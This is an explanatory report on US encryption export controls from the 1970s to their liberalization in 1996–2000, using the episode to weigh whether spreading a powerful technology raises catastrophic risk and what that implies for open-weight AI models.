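# Did spreading powerful technology raise or lower catastrophic risk? The record of encryption and what it says about AI

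## What strong encryption is, how it was controlled, and how the controls ended

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century it was used mainly by armies, diplomats and spies, and the United States government treated it as a weapon, so companies needed an arms export licence to sell strong encryption products abroad. Between 1996 and 2000 the government lifted most of those controls, a change usually called liberalization. Almost every phone now has strong encryption.

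Officials had warned that this spread would blind intelligence agencies and shelter terrorists. The episode is therefore a test of the general claim that a powerful technology is safer when many people hold it. Diffusion means that many independent holders acquire a capability, until no single gatekeeper can withdraw it. The question is whether diffusion raised or lowered catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of mass death or lasting damage to a whole society, as distinct from ordinary crime. Comparing the years before and after encryption spread cannot settle this alone, because so much else changed. The proper comparison is with what would have happened if governments had kept their restrictions, which nobody could observe. Governments now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence models that anyone can download, which is one reason to revisit the record.

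### Ciphers, keys and signatures

A cipher is a method for turning a readable message (the plaintext) into an unreadable one (the ciphertext), using a secret value called a key. In one very old cipher, the method is to move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the key is the number of places. An eavesdropper who knows the method has only 25 keys to try. Designers of modern ciphers usually publish the method, so secrecy depends entirely on the key, and an attacker who can't find a shortcut has to try keys one at a time.

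Key length, measured in bits, determines how long that search takes. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion values, which a single modern computer can try in days. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long. A 128-bit key takes nearly five thousand billion billion times as long as a 56-bit one, far beyond any machine that searches key by key. Much of the policy fight of the 1990s was about these three key lengths. Strong encryption is encryption that no known attacker can undo without the key when people use it properly. Proper use matters because a badly written program or a stolen password will defeat a good cipher.

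Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secrets first had to share a key, in person or by courier. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that removed this need, called public-key encryption. Each person has a pair of linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the owner's private key can unlock it. People who had never met could now communicate privately, as Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) explain in *Doomed to Repeat History*, a history from an advocacy group that favours strong encryption. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT built a working system, RSA, named after their initials.

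The key pair also makes digital signatures possible. The owner applies the private key to a message to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the owner signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A signature does not hide the message, and the dispute over encryption was always about secrecy. The National Research Council noted in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that uses such as signatures do not trouble police and intelligence agencies the way secrecy does.

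### Three tools of control

Before the 1970s, advanced cryptography in the United States was largely the business of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. When academics began to publish in the field, the agency pressured them. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes several cases. An NSA employee, acting unofficially, told a professional society of engineers that a conference talk by Hellman's Stanford group could violate export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers, and the talk went ahead. The agency also put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, though the order did not last. In 1980 the NSA offered to take over all federal funding of unclassified cryptographic research, which would have let it review every research proposal on secrecy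 grounds. The White House decided that the National Science Foundation should also keep funding the field.

The result was a voluntary scheme, begun in 1980, under which researchers sent papers to the NSA before publication. By 1996 the agency had asked for only a few changes, and the Council saw no lasting chilling effect on academic work. Within a few years of Diffie and Hellman's paper, pressure on researchers had failed to keep the central ideas secret.

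The government also influenced the encryption that companies built. In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards proposed a common cipher for government and commercial use, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM had developed. IBM's original version had a 128-bit key and the standard had a 56-bit one, and critics suspected the NSA of weakening it. A congressional review concluded that IBM had made the changes freely. Some of the NSA's suggestions seem to have strengthened DES against a form of attack that few outsiders then knew about, but the shorter key did weaken it. DES became a federal standard in 1977 and industries such as banking came to rely on it, so the government was promoting encryption while also trying to contain it.

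The main restraint was the export licence. Cryptographic products were on the US Munitions List, the State Department's register of military goods, and the NSA advised on which licences to grant. In the mid-1990s the list still covered most products with keys longer than 40 bits. The official purpose was to protect US intelligence gathering abroad. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, quoted a State Department official who argued that wider use of encryption would help foreign targets hide information from the United States, and that terrorists and drug smugglers would be among those who benefited.

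Americans could legally make and use any cipher at home, but the export controls still affected what they could get. Netscape, which made a leading web browser, produced a 128-bit edition for the domestic market and a 40-bit edition for export. The domestic edition was so much trouble to obtain that most American users ended up with the weaker one. Encryption that firms deliberately weakened so that they could sell it abroad, like that in the 40-bit edition, is called export-grade encryption. The National Research Council found that the controls had reduced the supply of strong encryption products inside the United States.

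Key escrow would instead let everyone have strong encryption while a third party kept a copy of each key for authorized government access (officials later preferred the term key recovery). AT&T announced an encrypted telephone in 1992, and the government wanted to prevent a mass market in devices that would defeat wiretaps. In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, a microchip for telephones. Kehl and colleagues describe how it was to work. Each chip had its own key. The government would split a copy of that key in two and give one part to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the renamed Bureau of Standards) and the other to the Treasury Department, so that neither could listen in alone. An extra field in the encrypted call let investigators identify the right key, and with legal authorization they could obtain both parts. The chip's cipher, Skipjack, was classified,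 so the public could not inspect it.

Only two of the 320 comments that the standards institute received were favourable. Diffie objected that escrow brought back the trusted third party that public-key encryption had made unnecessary. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose a phone with a government key in it when alternatives existed. One alternative was Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting e-mail and files that Philip Zimmermann had released publicly in 1991. The government still adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994. A researcher found a technical flaw that spring, and the chip never came into wide use. Officials then turned to escrow in software, and in 1995 they proposed easier export terms for products with keys of up to 64 bits if a third party held copies of the keys.

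### How the controls ended

In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises Congress and federal agencies on science, reviewed the whole policy. The committee concluded that wide civilian use of cryptography was inevitable in the long run and that its advantages on balance outweighed its disadvantages. Thirteen of the sixteen members had security clearances, and they reported that the classified material was not essential to the general picture. This somewhat weakened the argument that outsiders would think differently if they knew what the agencies knew.

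The committee's recommendations were more cautious than its verdict. It wanted export controls relaxed "but not eliminated." Products with 56-bit DES should be easy to export, while stronger ones should be quickly exportable only to approved companies that would hand over decrypted data on a lawful request. The remaining controls would give the intelligence agencies time to adapt. The committee advised against pushing escrow aggressively, since nobody had run such a system at scale or shown that it would solve the worst problems facing the police, but it thought the government should try escrow on its own communications. It also accepted that some investigations would suffer. The committee was making a forecast before encryption was in mass use, and it relied partly on the view that governments could not stop the spread in any case. It weighed privacy, commerce, crime and intelligence, but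 did not try to estimate the odds of a catastrophe.

President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods in November 1996. He cited growing legitimate use and the market's economic value in a memorandum in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1996). The transfer itself loosened the controls very little. In the executive order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), Clinton maintained that exports could harm national security even where foreign firms sold comparable products, gave the Justice Department a vote on licence disputes, and listed building a key recovery system among the aims of the controls. For a time, companies could export stronger products only if they agreed to retain keys, but the administration dropped this condition under pressure from industry and privacy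 groups.

Meanwhile, a lawsuit challenged the licence requirement. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence even for his academic paper about it, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. He sued in 1995 and won in the district court. On 6 May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the ruling by two votes to one.

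The court had to decide whether encryption source code counts as speech. Source code is the text of a program as a programmer writes it, before a computer translates it into machine instructions. The government wanted to control encryption software because of what it does, regardless of any ideas it might express. Judge Betty Fletcher answered that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to express ideas precisely and let colleagues test them. She held that making them get a licence before exporting it was a prior restraint, the form of censorship that American courts tolerate least. The rule had no real criteria for refusing a licence, no firm time limit once a case went to the president, and no review by a judge. Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow and did not make all software speech. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that exporting encryption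 code is closer to supplying a device than to speaking, because most people who obtain the code want to run it rather than read it.

The ruling is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion and granted a rehearing before a larger panel, but the rehearing never took place. The government changed its rules, the appeals court sent the case back, and in 2003 the district judge ruled that Bernstein had no standing to continue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Peter Junger, a law professor who had brought a similar suit in Ohio, argued in a comment that LinuxSecurity reposted as *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* that his own Sixth Circuit appeal is the leading authority for treating programs as protected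 speech. The litigation put pressure on the government, but no final judgment forced it to lift its controls on encryption.

The White House had announced the new policy on 16 September 1999, two weeks before the court withdrew its opinion. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect on 14 January. Companies could export encryption of any key length to private buyers in almost any country after a technical review, and could ship after 30 days if the bureau raised no objection. Retail products could go to foreign governments as well. Programmers could post freely available source code on the internet without review if they sent the bureau a copy or the address. The new rules went well beyond what the National Research Council had recommended four years earlier.

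### Which controls remain

The rules of 2000 still required a licence for non-retail sales to governments and kept the restrictions on Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Later changes mostly loosened the controls further. Under a 2021 rule, publishers of source code that uses standard encryption no longer have to notify anyone, according to the law firm Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021).

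The United States stopped trying to keep ordinary encryption from the public but kept some control over what foreign states can buy. The main licence exception for encryption, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, still excludes embargoed countries. The bureau also requires companies to get a licence before selling customized encryption or tools for breaking into networks to governments outside a list of favoured countries. The State Department still controls encryption for military use.

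### Legal release and actual spread

Permission to export strong encryption did not make its use universal. Some people had it well before 2000 through PGP, a program that provided end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, not the company carrying the message. Most people did not install it. In the years after liberalization, encrypted connections became normal for online banking and shopping, but eavesdroppers could still read much ordinary browsing and e-mail.

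The larger change came in the 2010s. Kehl and colleagues date it to 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed the scale of the agency's surveillance. American companies then expanded their use of HTTPS, which encrypts web connections, and began to offer end-to-end encryption for messages. In September 2014 Apple announced that its new phone software would encrypt a phone's contents by default, and Google followed within days. End-to-end encryption by default spread among popular messaging services later in the decade.

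HTTPS protects data on its way to a company, which can usually still read it and hand it to the police under a warrant. End-to-end encryption prevents the company from reading messages, so the police can't get their contents from it. Encryption that is on by default also protects people who would never have installed PGP, including careless criminals and the people they might have robbed. Because most of the change in use came well after the change in the law in January 2000, comparing crime or terrorism just before and just after that date would miss most of its effect. Records from the early 2000s show what happened when strong encryption was legal to export but still took some effort to use. Evidence on the effects of default encryption has to come from the mid-2010s onwards.

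## How wider access to a capability can raise or lower risk

The dispute over encryption exports was partly about whom the controls held back. Officials and their critics made different assumptions about substitutes, skill and the quality of the available defences. Researchers have since stated these assumptions more precisely, mostly in debates about AI and software security, and their work indicates what to look for in the historical record.

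### Who can use new knowledge

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing research that people could misuse leads to more misuse or less. The year before, the AI company OpenAI had delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a program that generates text, because it feared misuse. Critics of the delay used an argument from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this argument might hold for software but not for other fields, so they listed the factors it depends on.

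Attackers gain little from publication if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers. They also gain little if they can't understand it, or lack the money and equipment to apply it. Those who gain most can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on the form of publication. A paper with a new idea mainly helps highly capable groups that were close to discovering it, whereas working code helps people with much less skill.

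Defenders, too, may already know of the danger or be unable to act on the warning. They also need a remedy that works and a way to get it to everyone at risk. A software company can often write a fix within weeks and send it over the internet, but other remedies are much harder to spread. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze, who had earlier found the flaw in the Clipper chip, showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. The only complete fix was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world.

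Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers. A foreign intelligence service may not need a published method, but many weaker groups might. This is a problem for anyone who defends the spread of encryption only by arguing that serious adversaries already had good ciphers. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the argument that publishing is fine because someone else will do it soon. If every researcher reasons this way, everything gets published, so each should ask what rule the whole field ought to follow. That advice is reasonable for a community that can agree on a rule, but it is harder to apply to a government whose companies compete with foreign ones it doesn't control, as was the case for the United States in the 1990s.

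The scheme needs some adjustment for encryption, because encryption is itself a defence. A shopper who encrypts a card number is defending against thieves. But a gang can use the same mathematics to encrypt its messages and hide an attack, and then the defenders are the police, who have to find another way to investigate. Wider access to encryption can therefore help defenders like the shopper and hurt defenders like the police.

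### When both sides do more

The offence-defence balance measures whether a gain in capability helps attackers do more harm than it helps defenders prevent. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that the balance can shift from favouring one side to favouring the other as both increase their effort, even if neither outpaces the other. It is therefore not a fixed property of a technology, though people often treat it as one.

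Their clearest example is the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has *N* flaws that nobody has found yet. An attacker and a defender both search, and each finds a random selection. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it, because the defender fixes whatever it finds. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, the expected number that the attacker can use is

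*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Giving everyone better tools for finding software flaws helps attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has ten flaws. If each side finds one, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker can expect to have 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed. That number rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 when each finds eight and to zero when each finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of a land invasion. A small defending army leaves gaps along the border where the attacker can concentrate, but a large enough one can defend the whole border.

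The pattern holds only if a defender can win at any point it fully covers and can eventually cover every point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because each interceptor has some chance of missing and interceptors would get in one another's way long before they formed a complete barrier. If half the interceptors miss, five attacking missiles get through when each side fires ten, and fifty get through when each side fires a hundred, so more effort on both sides means more damage.

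The software result also rests on simplifications. Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that nobody adds new flaws during the search, although programmers do so constantly. They also assumed that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, and noted that defenders would do better if both sides tended to find the same flaws. The formula leaves out the time users take to install fixes. The model alone does not establish where real software lies on the curve. For a historical test, the main lesson is that the first years after a technology spreads may give the wrong idea of its later effects.

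Some writers doubt that technologies have a balance between offence and defence. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a defensive technology such as missile defence can make war more likely, and that peace depends more on statecraft than on inventions. The objection is strongest for rivalry between states, where each side reacts to what the other builds. It is weaker for everyday uses of encryption, where the attacker is often a thief with no strategic relationship to the victim.

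### Added risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the harm that release adds beyond what attackers could do with the substitutes they already have. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to open-weight models, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Their method is to specify the threat, estimate the existing risk and defences, and then assess what risk release would add and how hard that added risk would be to defend against. They reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including computer attacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), evaluators still mostly fail to assess it systematically.

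The comparison is sensible, but its result depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Measured against the second baseline, each new model can appear to add little risk while the total keeps rising. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" problem. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5 per cent from its previous level, the total rises by 63 per cent.

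Open release makes the problem worse because a developer can't withdraw an earlier release. For that reason, the *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reject approving each open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one. Some older industries use an absolute limit. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), American aviation rules allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. Regulators can set such a limit because they have long records of how aircraft fail, but nobody had a comparable record for encryption in 1996.

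In the encryption debate, the natural baseline for judging the risk of American exports was the foreign software already on sale. President Clinton's 1996 executive order refused to treat that software's availability as decisive. This position had some logic, because a cipher that people have to seek out, install and learn is a poor substitute for one built into software that everybody already uses. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the user, so a single figure for marginal risk can hide large differences between groups.

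### Whom a delay holds back

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a laboratory deciding whether to release an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence. The model has separate terms for three groups. Sophisticated adversaries are states or well-funded groups that can build, steal or buy a substitute. Opportunistic attackers can act only if the capability is cheap and easy to get. Defenders are the many scattered people and organizations that protect computer systems. If the laboratory withholds the system, adversaries and defenders both look for a substitute, and a group's substitution rate is how quickly it finds one.

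Write λ for this rate per year, and assume, as Commey does, that it stays constant. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is then e^(−λ*t*), the formula that also describes radioactive decay, and the average wait is 1/λ years. Release gives the group access immediately. It therefore raises the group's chance of having the capability at time *t* from 1 − e^(−λ*t*) to 1, a difference of e^(−λ*t*). If *q* stands for how useful the capability is to the group, the expected gain from release at time *t* is

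gain = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

Commey's example uses a rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. Opportunistic attackers can hardly get a substitute, so their rate is close to zero. If the capability is worth one unit to everyone, the gains are as follows.

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait without release | Gain at one year | Gain at three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
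| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 0 | very long | almost 1 | almost 1 |

In this example, withholding the model leaves defenders further behind sophisticated adversaries, who get around the restriction sooner than defenders do. Releasing it closes that gap but helps opportunistic attackers most. Their gain hardly shrinks over time because, without the release, they still would not have found a substitute after three years.

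These rates are assumptions that nobody has measured, and Commey calls the values illustrative. Modest changes to the model's assumptions can remove the defenders' advantage. In the full version of the model, usefulness is 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, which brings the one-year gains to 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. If the capability were less than 78 per cent as useful to defenders as to adversaries, the adversaries would gain more. Adversaries also gain more if defenders find substitutes faster than they do. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.82 units to the adversaries and 0.22 to the defenders.

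A gain in capability also has to do some good or harm before it matters. Commey therefore weights each gain, and compares

(harm prevented per unit) × (defenders' gain)

with

(harm done per unit) × (sophisticated adversaries' gain) + (harm done per unit) × (opportunistic attackers' gain) + irreversible loss

Sophisticated and opportunistic attackers can do different amounts of harm per unit. The last term covers expected losses that arise because nobody can recall a released model. Suppose this term is zero and a unit prevents as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in sophisticated attackers' hands. With the one-year gains in the table, release then reduces harm only if a unit does less than about a ninth as much damage in opportunistic attackers' hands. That might be true if these attackers are mostly clumsy thieves, but not if some of them could start an epidemic.

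When a hostile state already has an equivalent capability, withholding the technology does not affect that state and deprives defenders of a tool. Withholding it can then be justified only by the misuse by others and the irreversible losses this prevents. Encryption controls may have come close to this case for the major powers, which had their own cryptographers, but not necessarily for smaller states.

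A developer can give selected defenders a capability some time before releasing it to the public, and this period is called a defender-first window. The head start helps only if the defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Under Commey's standard assumptions, a typical defender has about a 70 per cent chance of doing so within a year. If defenders are slow and adversaries fast (rates of 0.5 and 4 a year), the chance falls to 11 per cent, and even a window that never closed would barely improve it. The National Research Council's case for keeping some encryption controls also depended on relative speed, because delay was useful only to the extent that the intelligence agencies adapted faster than their targets found other ciphers.

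Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs to test how much the choice of policy depends on them. Continued control came out best in 18 per cent of the runs, a defender-first window in 31 per cent, release with removable safeguards in 44 per cent, and release with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These figures are not odds, because they depend on the range of values chosen for each input. The share for control fell to 8 per cent when Commey narrowed the ranges and rose to 32 per cent when he widened them. The model is more useful for identifying what a decision depends on than for making one. It is particularly limited on catastrophes, since the user has to supply an estimate of how bad one would be.

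### When one user is enough

Weighing total harm against total benefit works best when no single user can do very much damage. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers what happens when a single user can. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot uninvent a technology.

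Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Governments could try to keep the easier method secret, but other physicists would discover it, and even a ban on physics research would make people wonder what the government was hiding. Some people would eventually use the method, out of hatred or delusion, or to extort money. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, would be willing to cause mass destruction and impossible to deter.

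Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He counts an event as devastating if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts global output by more than half for over a decade. The dangerous starting point is what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, countries can't reliably solve problems that require cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives, including in a few cases a wish to destroy.

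The more damage each use of a technology does, the harder it can be to use and still pose a catastrophic risk. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, terrorism would become much worse, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a disease that kills billions, a single success would be catastrophic. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because for many possible weapons the remaining half would still be more than enough to cause a catastrophe.

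A technology could benefit nearly everyone who gets it and still be too dangerous to spread, so average effects should be treated with suspicion. Bostrom does not claim that such a technology exists. He regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubts that progress is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

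A cipher cannot kill anyone, so encryption is not what Bostrom calls a black ball. But it could still raise catastrophic risk by weakening what he calls preventive policing, because it could make it harder for the police to find the rare person who is preparing an attack by other means. The size of that effect depends on how much investigators rely on reading messages, and it might grow if other technologies put mass killing within reach of small groups.

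### The danger of keeping control

Bostrom regards secrecy as a stopgap at best, because other people can rediscover an idea, so his argument does not lead straight to export controls. He thinks slowing down dangerous technologies can still be worthwhile if it allows protective ones to arrive first. But for lasting safety against a weapon that anyone could make, he thinks states would need to watch their citizens closely enough to stop an attack while it is being prepared. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while software looks for suspicious behaviour and reports it to human officers. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He acknowledges that it would have very serious downsides but says almost nothing about them, because his paper is about what the hypothesis would imply if it were true.

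Restricting a technology can increase one catastrophic risk while reducing another. A government that controlled all private communication could use that control to stay in power indefinitely, which would do lasting damage to a whole society. Key escrow posed a small version of this risk. Splitting each Clipper key between two agencies would have protected people from misconduct by one agency but not from a government that controlled both.

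Kapoor and colleagues raise the same concern about AI. They argue that companies with closed models decide alone what behaviour is acceptable in systems that many people depend on, while open-weight models let others make different choices. They also worry that a fault in one widely used model could affect everything built on it. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that put a huge number of machines at risk because so many relied on chips from Intel or designs from ARM. Someone who counts only the harm that users might do will therefore underestimate the risk of restriction, though neither point shows that open release is safer.

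Commey combines several such dangers, including surveillance, censorship and political capture of the provider, into general cost terms that have not been measured either. Their size matters, since control was the best policy in 26 per cent of the runs with the lowest one-time cost from failures of a controlled system, but in 13 per cent of those with the highest. Commey also points out that a company's interests are a poor guide to whether it should release a model. Withholding a model protects the company's subscription income whether or not the delay makes anyone safer, while releasing one can undercut a competitor even if strangers are harmed by misuse.

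### What a historical case must supply

A useful history has to show how long each group would have waited for a substitute. For encryption, this depends on when foreign states, criminal organizations, banks and ordinary users could get strong ciphers despite the controls, and how good those ciphers were. The history also has to distinguish having encryption from using it, since a bank may own an encryption program for years before using it to protect customers' connections.

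A historian should separately count the people who gain a capability only through its wider release, such as careless criminals who are protected because encryption is on by default. The historian then has to weigh the harm these people do against the attacks that encryption prevented, which are much harder to count because no one reports a theft that never happened. The comparison should also include harm from controls on the technology, such as weak products that stayed in use, and any harm that governments could not undo once the technology had spread.

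Casualty figures do not settle whether wider access to a capability raises or lowers risk. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply to an essay that found long-run data reassuring, objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance between attack and defence. Attacks can become easier while deaths fall, because deterrence holds or fewer people want to fight.

Twenty-five years without a catastrophe after liberalization is only weak evidence that the risk of one is low. If the yearly chance is constant, that record is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a chance as high as 11 per cent a year, which would be intolerable. Individual plots and investigations can reveal more, because they sometimes show whether the attackers used encryption, whether the police had other leads, and whether reading the messages would have changed what happened.

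## Whom the encryption controls delayed and what weaknesses they left

By the 1990s, senior American officials no longer expected to keep strong encryption from foreigners forever. After talking to them, the National Research Council concluded that the export controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies were developing. A fair test of the controls is therefore how long they held back each group and what harm the delay did. People could get around the controls by building products from published research, buying from foreign companies or downloading free programs.

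### Published research

In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that its papers on cryptography might break the law on arms exports. He did not name Martin Hellman, but he listed the journal issues that contained Hellman's articles. Reporters at *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that publishing was legal, but warned that the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him if he lost in court. At a conference at Cornell that October, Hellman presented his students' papers while they stood beside him on the stage, because the lawyer had thought that a professor could survive a long court case better than a student could (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014).

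By then the ideas were circulating. *Scientific American* had described RSA in August, and its inventors received 7,000 requests for a free technical report. Bobby Ray Inman, who became director of the NSA that summer, wanted a law to restrict cryptographic research, but the proposal had no chance in Congress. He settled for voluntary review of papers. Researchers had submitted 25 by 1982, according to *Regulating Contested Reality*, a short history of the regulations (Foley, 2019). The Justice Department had already concluded that applying the arms rules to publications was unconstitutional, so foreign engineers could read American research and build products from it.

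The agency had more influence over technical standards. In a 1979 speech Inman denied that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it, but documents declassified since show that the agency pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56 bits, which made the key 256 times harder to find by trial and error than a 48-bit one. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the agency wanted a cipher that would protect people and companies from competitors, but not from a country that made a dedicated effort to break it.

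### Foreign products

Critics of the controls often cited the number of encryption products sold abroad. In June 1993 a trade group for software publishers listed 143 foreign products and 133 American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used DES, according to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a history of key escrow based on interviews with 11 people involved in the dispute. By March 1996 a survey by the company Trusted Information Systems had identified 1,181 products worldwide. The Cato Institute's *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* called the controls futile, noting that foreigners had their own strong ciphers, such as IDEA and GOST.

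These counts overstate how many products a foreign buyer could rely on. At one stage Trusted Information Systems had identified more than 800 products and had brochures for them, but it had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products themselves. The National Research Council read some of the brochures for foreign products and found serious weaknesses. One British program accepted a key of a single character. A Danish program used DES but made users type the key as eight ordinary characters. A user who typed only lower-case letters had about 209 billion possible keys, fewer than a 40-bit key allows. An Israeli product had a "super-password" that the vendor supplied.

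American encryption products were not clearly better than foreign ones. A reviewer with no training in cryptography opened protected files from four of eight popular American programs in under two hours. But American companies made the word processors, browsers and operating systems that people already used, which gave them one great advantage. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. A foreign customer could buy a separate encryption program, but then had to persuade correspondents to use it too.

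### A program exported as a book

PGP, Philip Zimmermann's free encryption program, spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. US Customs began investigating its export in 1993, and prosecutors dropped the case three years later without giving a reason. The export rules treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked to export a disk of source code from *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that had already sold more than 1,500 copies overseas. The State Department ruled that the disk was a defence article, and a judge dismissed Karn's challenge.

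PGP's supporters took advantage of this difference. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, and Hortmann (1995), a mathematician at the University of Bremen, described in *new source of PGP sourcecode* how he rebuilt version 2.6.1 from it with a scanner. He noted that international book distributors seemed to ignore the warning that the book might not be exportable. PGP Inc. repeated the method in 1997 with version 5. Hoffman (2020), who worked at the company, recalls in *The History of Code is Free Speech* that it printed the code so that sending it abroad would not break the law, and used a typeface that computers could read easily.

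The printed PGP 5.0 source code ran to 12 volumes and 6,000 pages. Activists led by Ståle Schumacher took it to Norway and scanned it, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. Antonomasia (1997) told a cryptography mailing list in *Text Formatting in Literary Works* that about 80 volunteers corrected the scanner's errors. The finished code appeared on a University of Oslo website that August. IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* expressed uncertainty about whether any American court had approved this form of export.

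This work produced a copy that people could defend as legal, but someone had already put the program on a Dutch server. The export rules could hardly keep PGP in the United States, but most people did not want to use it anyway. Mitch Kapor, who co-founded the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Jarvis and Martin that only a technical expert could use it.

### Who had to wait

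The National Research Council found that the controls affected users in very different ways. The delays in this table are inferred from the Council's findings, because nobody measured how long each group waited.

| Group | Route to strong encryption in the mid-1990s | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Major powers | Designed their own ciphers | Little or none |
| Banks | Used an exemption for financial products | Little |
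| Determined individuals and groups | Used PGP or a foreign program | Short, if they had the skill |
| Smaller states and foreign companies | Bought foreign products of uneven quality or sought a licence | Longer |
| Ordinary users, including Americans | Had to replace a weak default | Probably longest |

Vermeer (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organization RAND. He judged that the controls very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users still got it, including those who probably worried the security agencies most. His evidence on both points is the Council's 1996 study, so his report provides limited independent confirmation.

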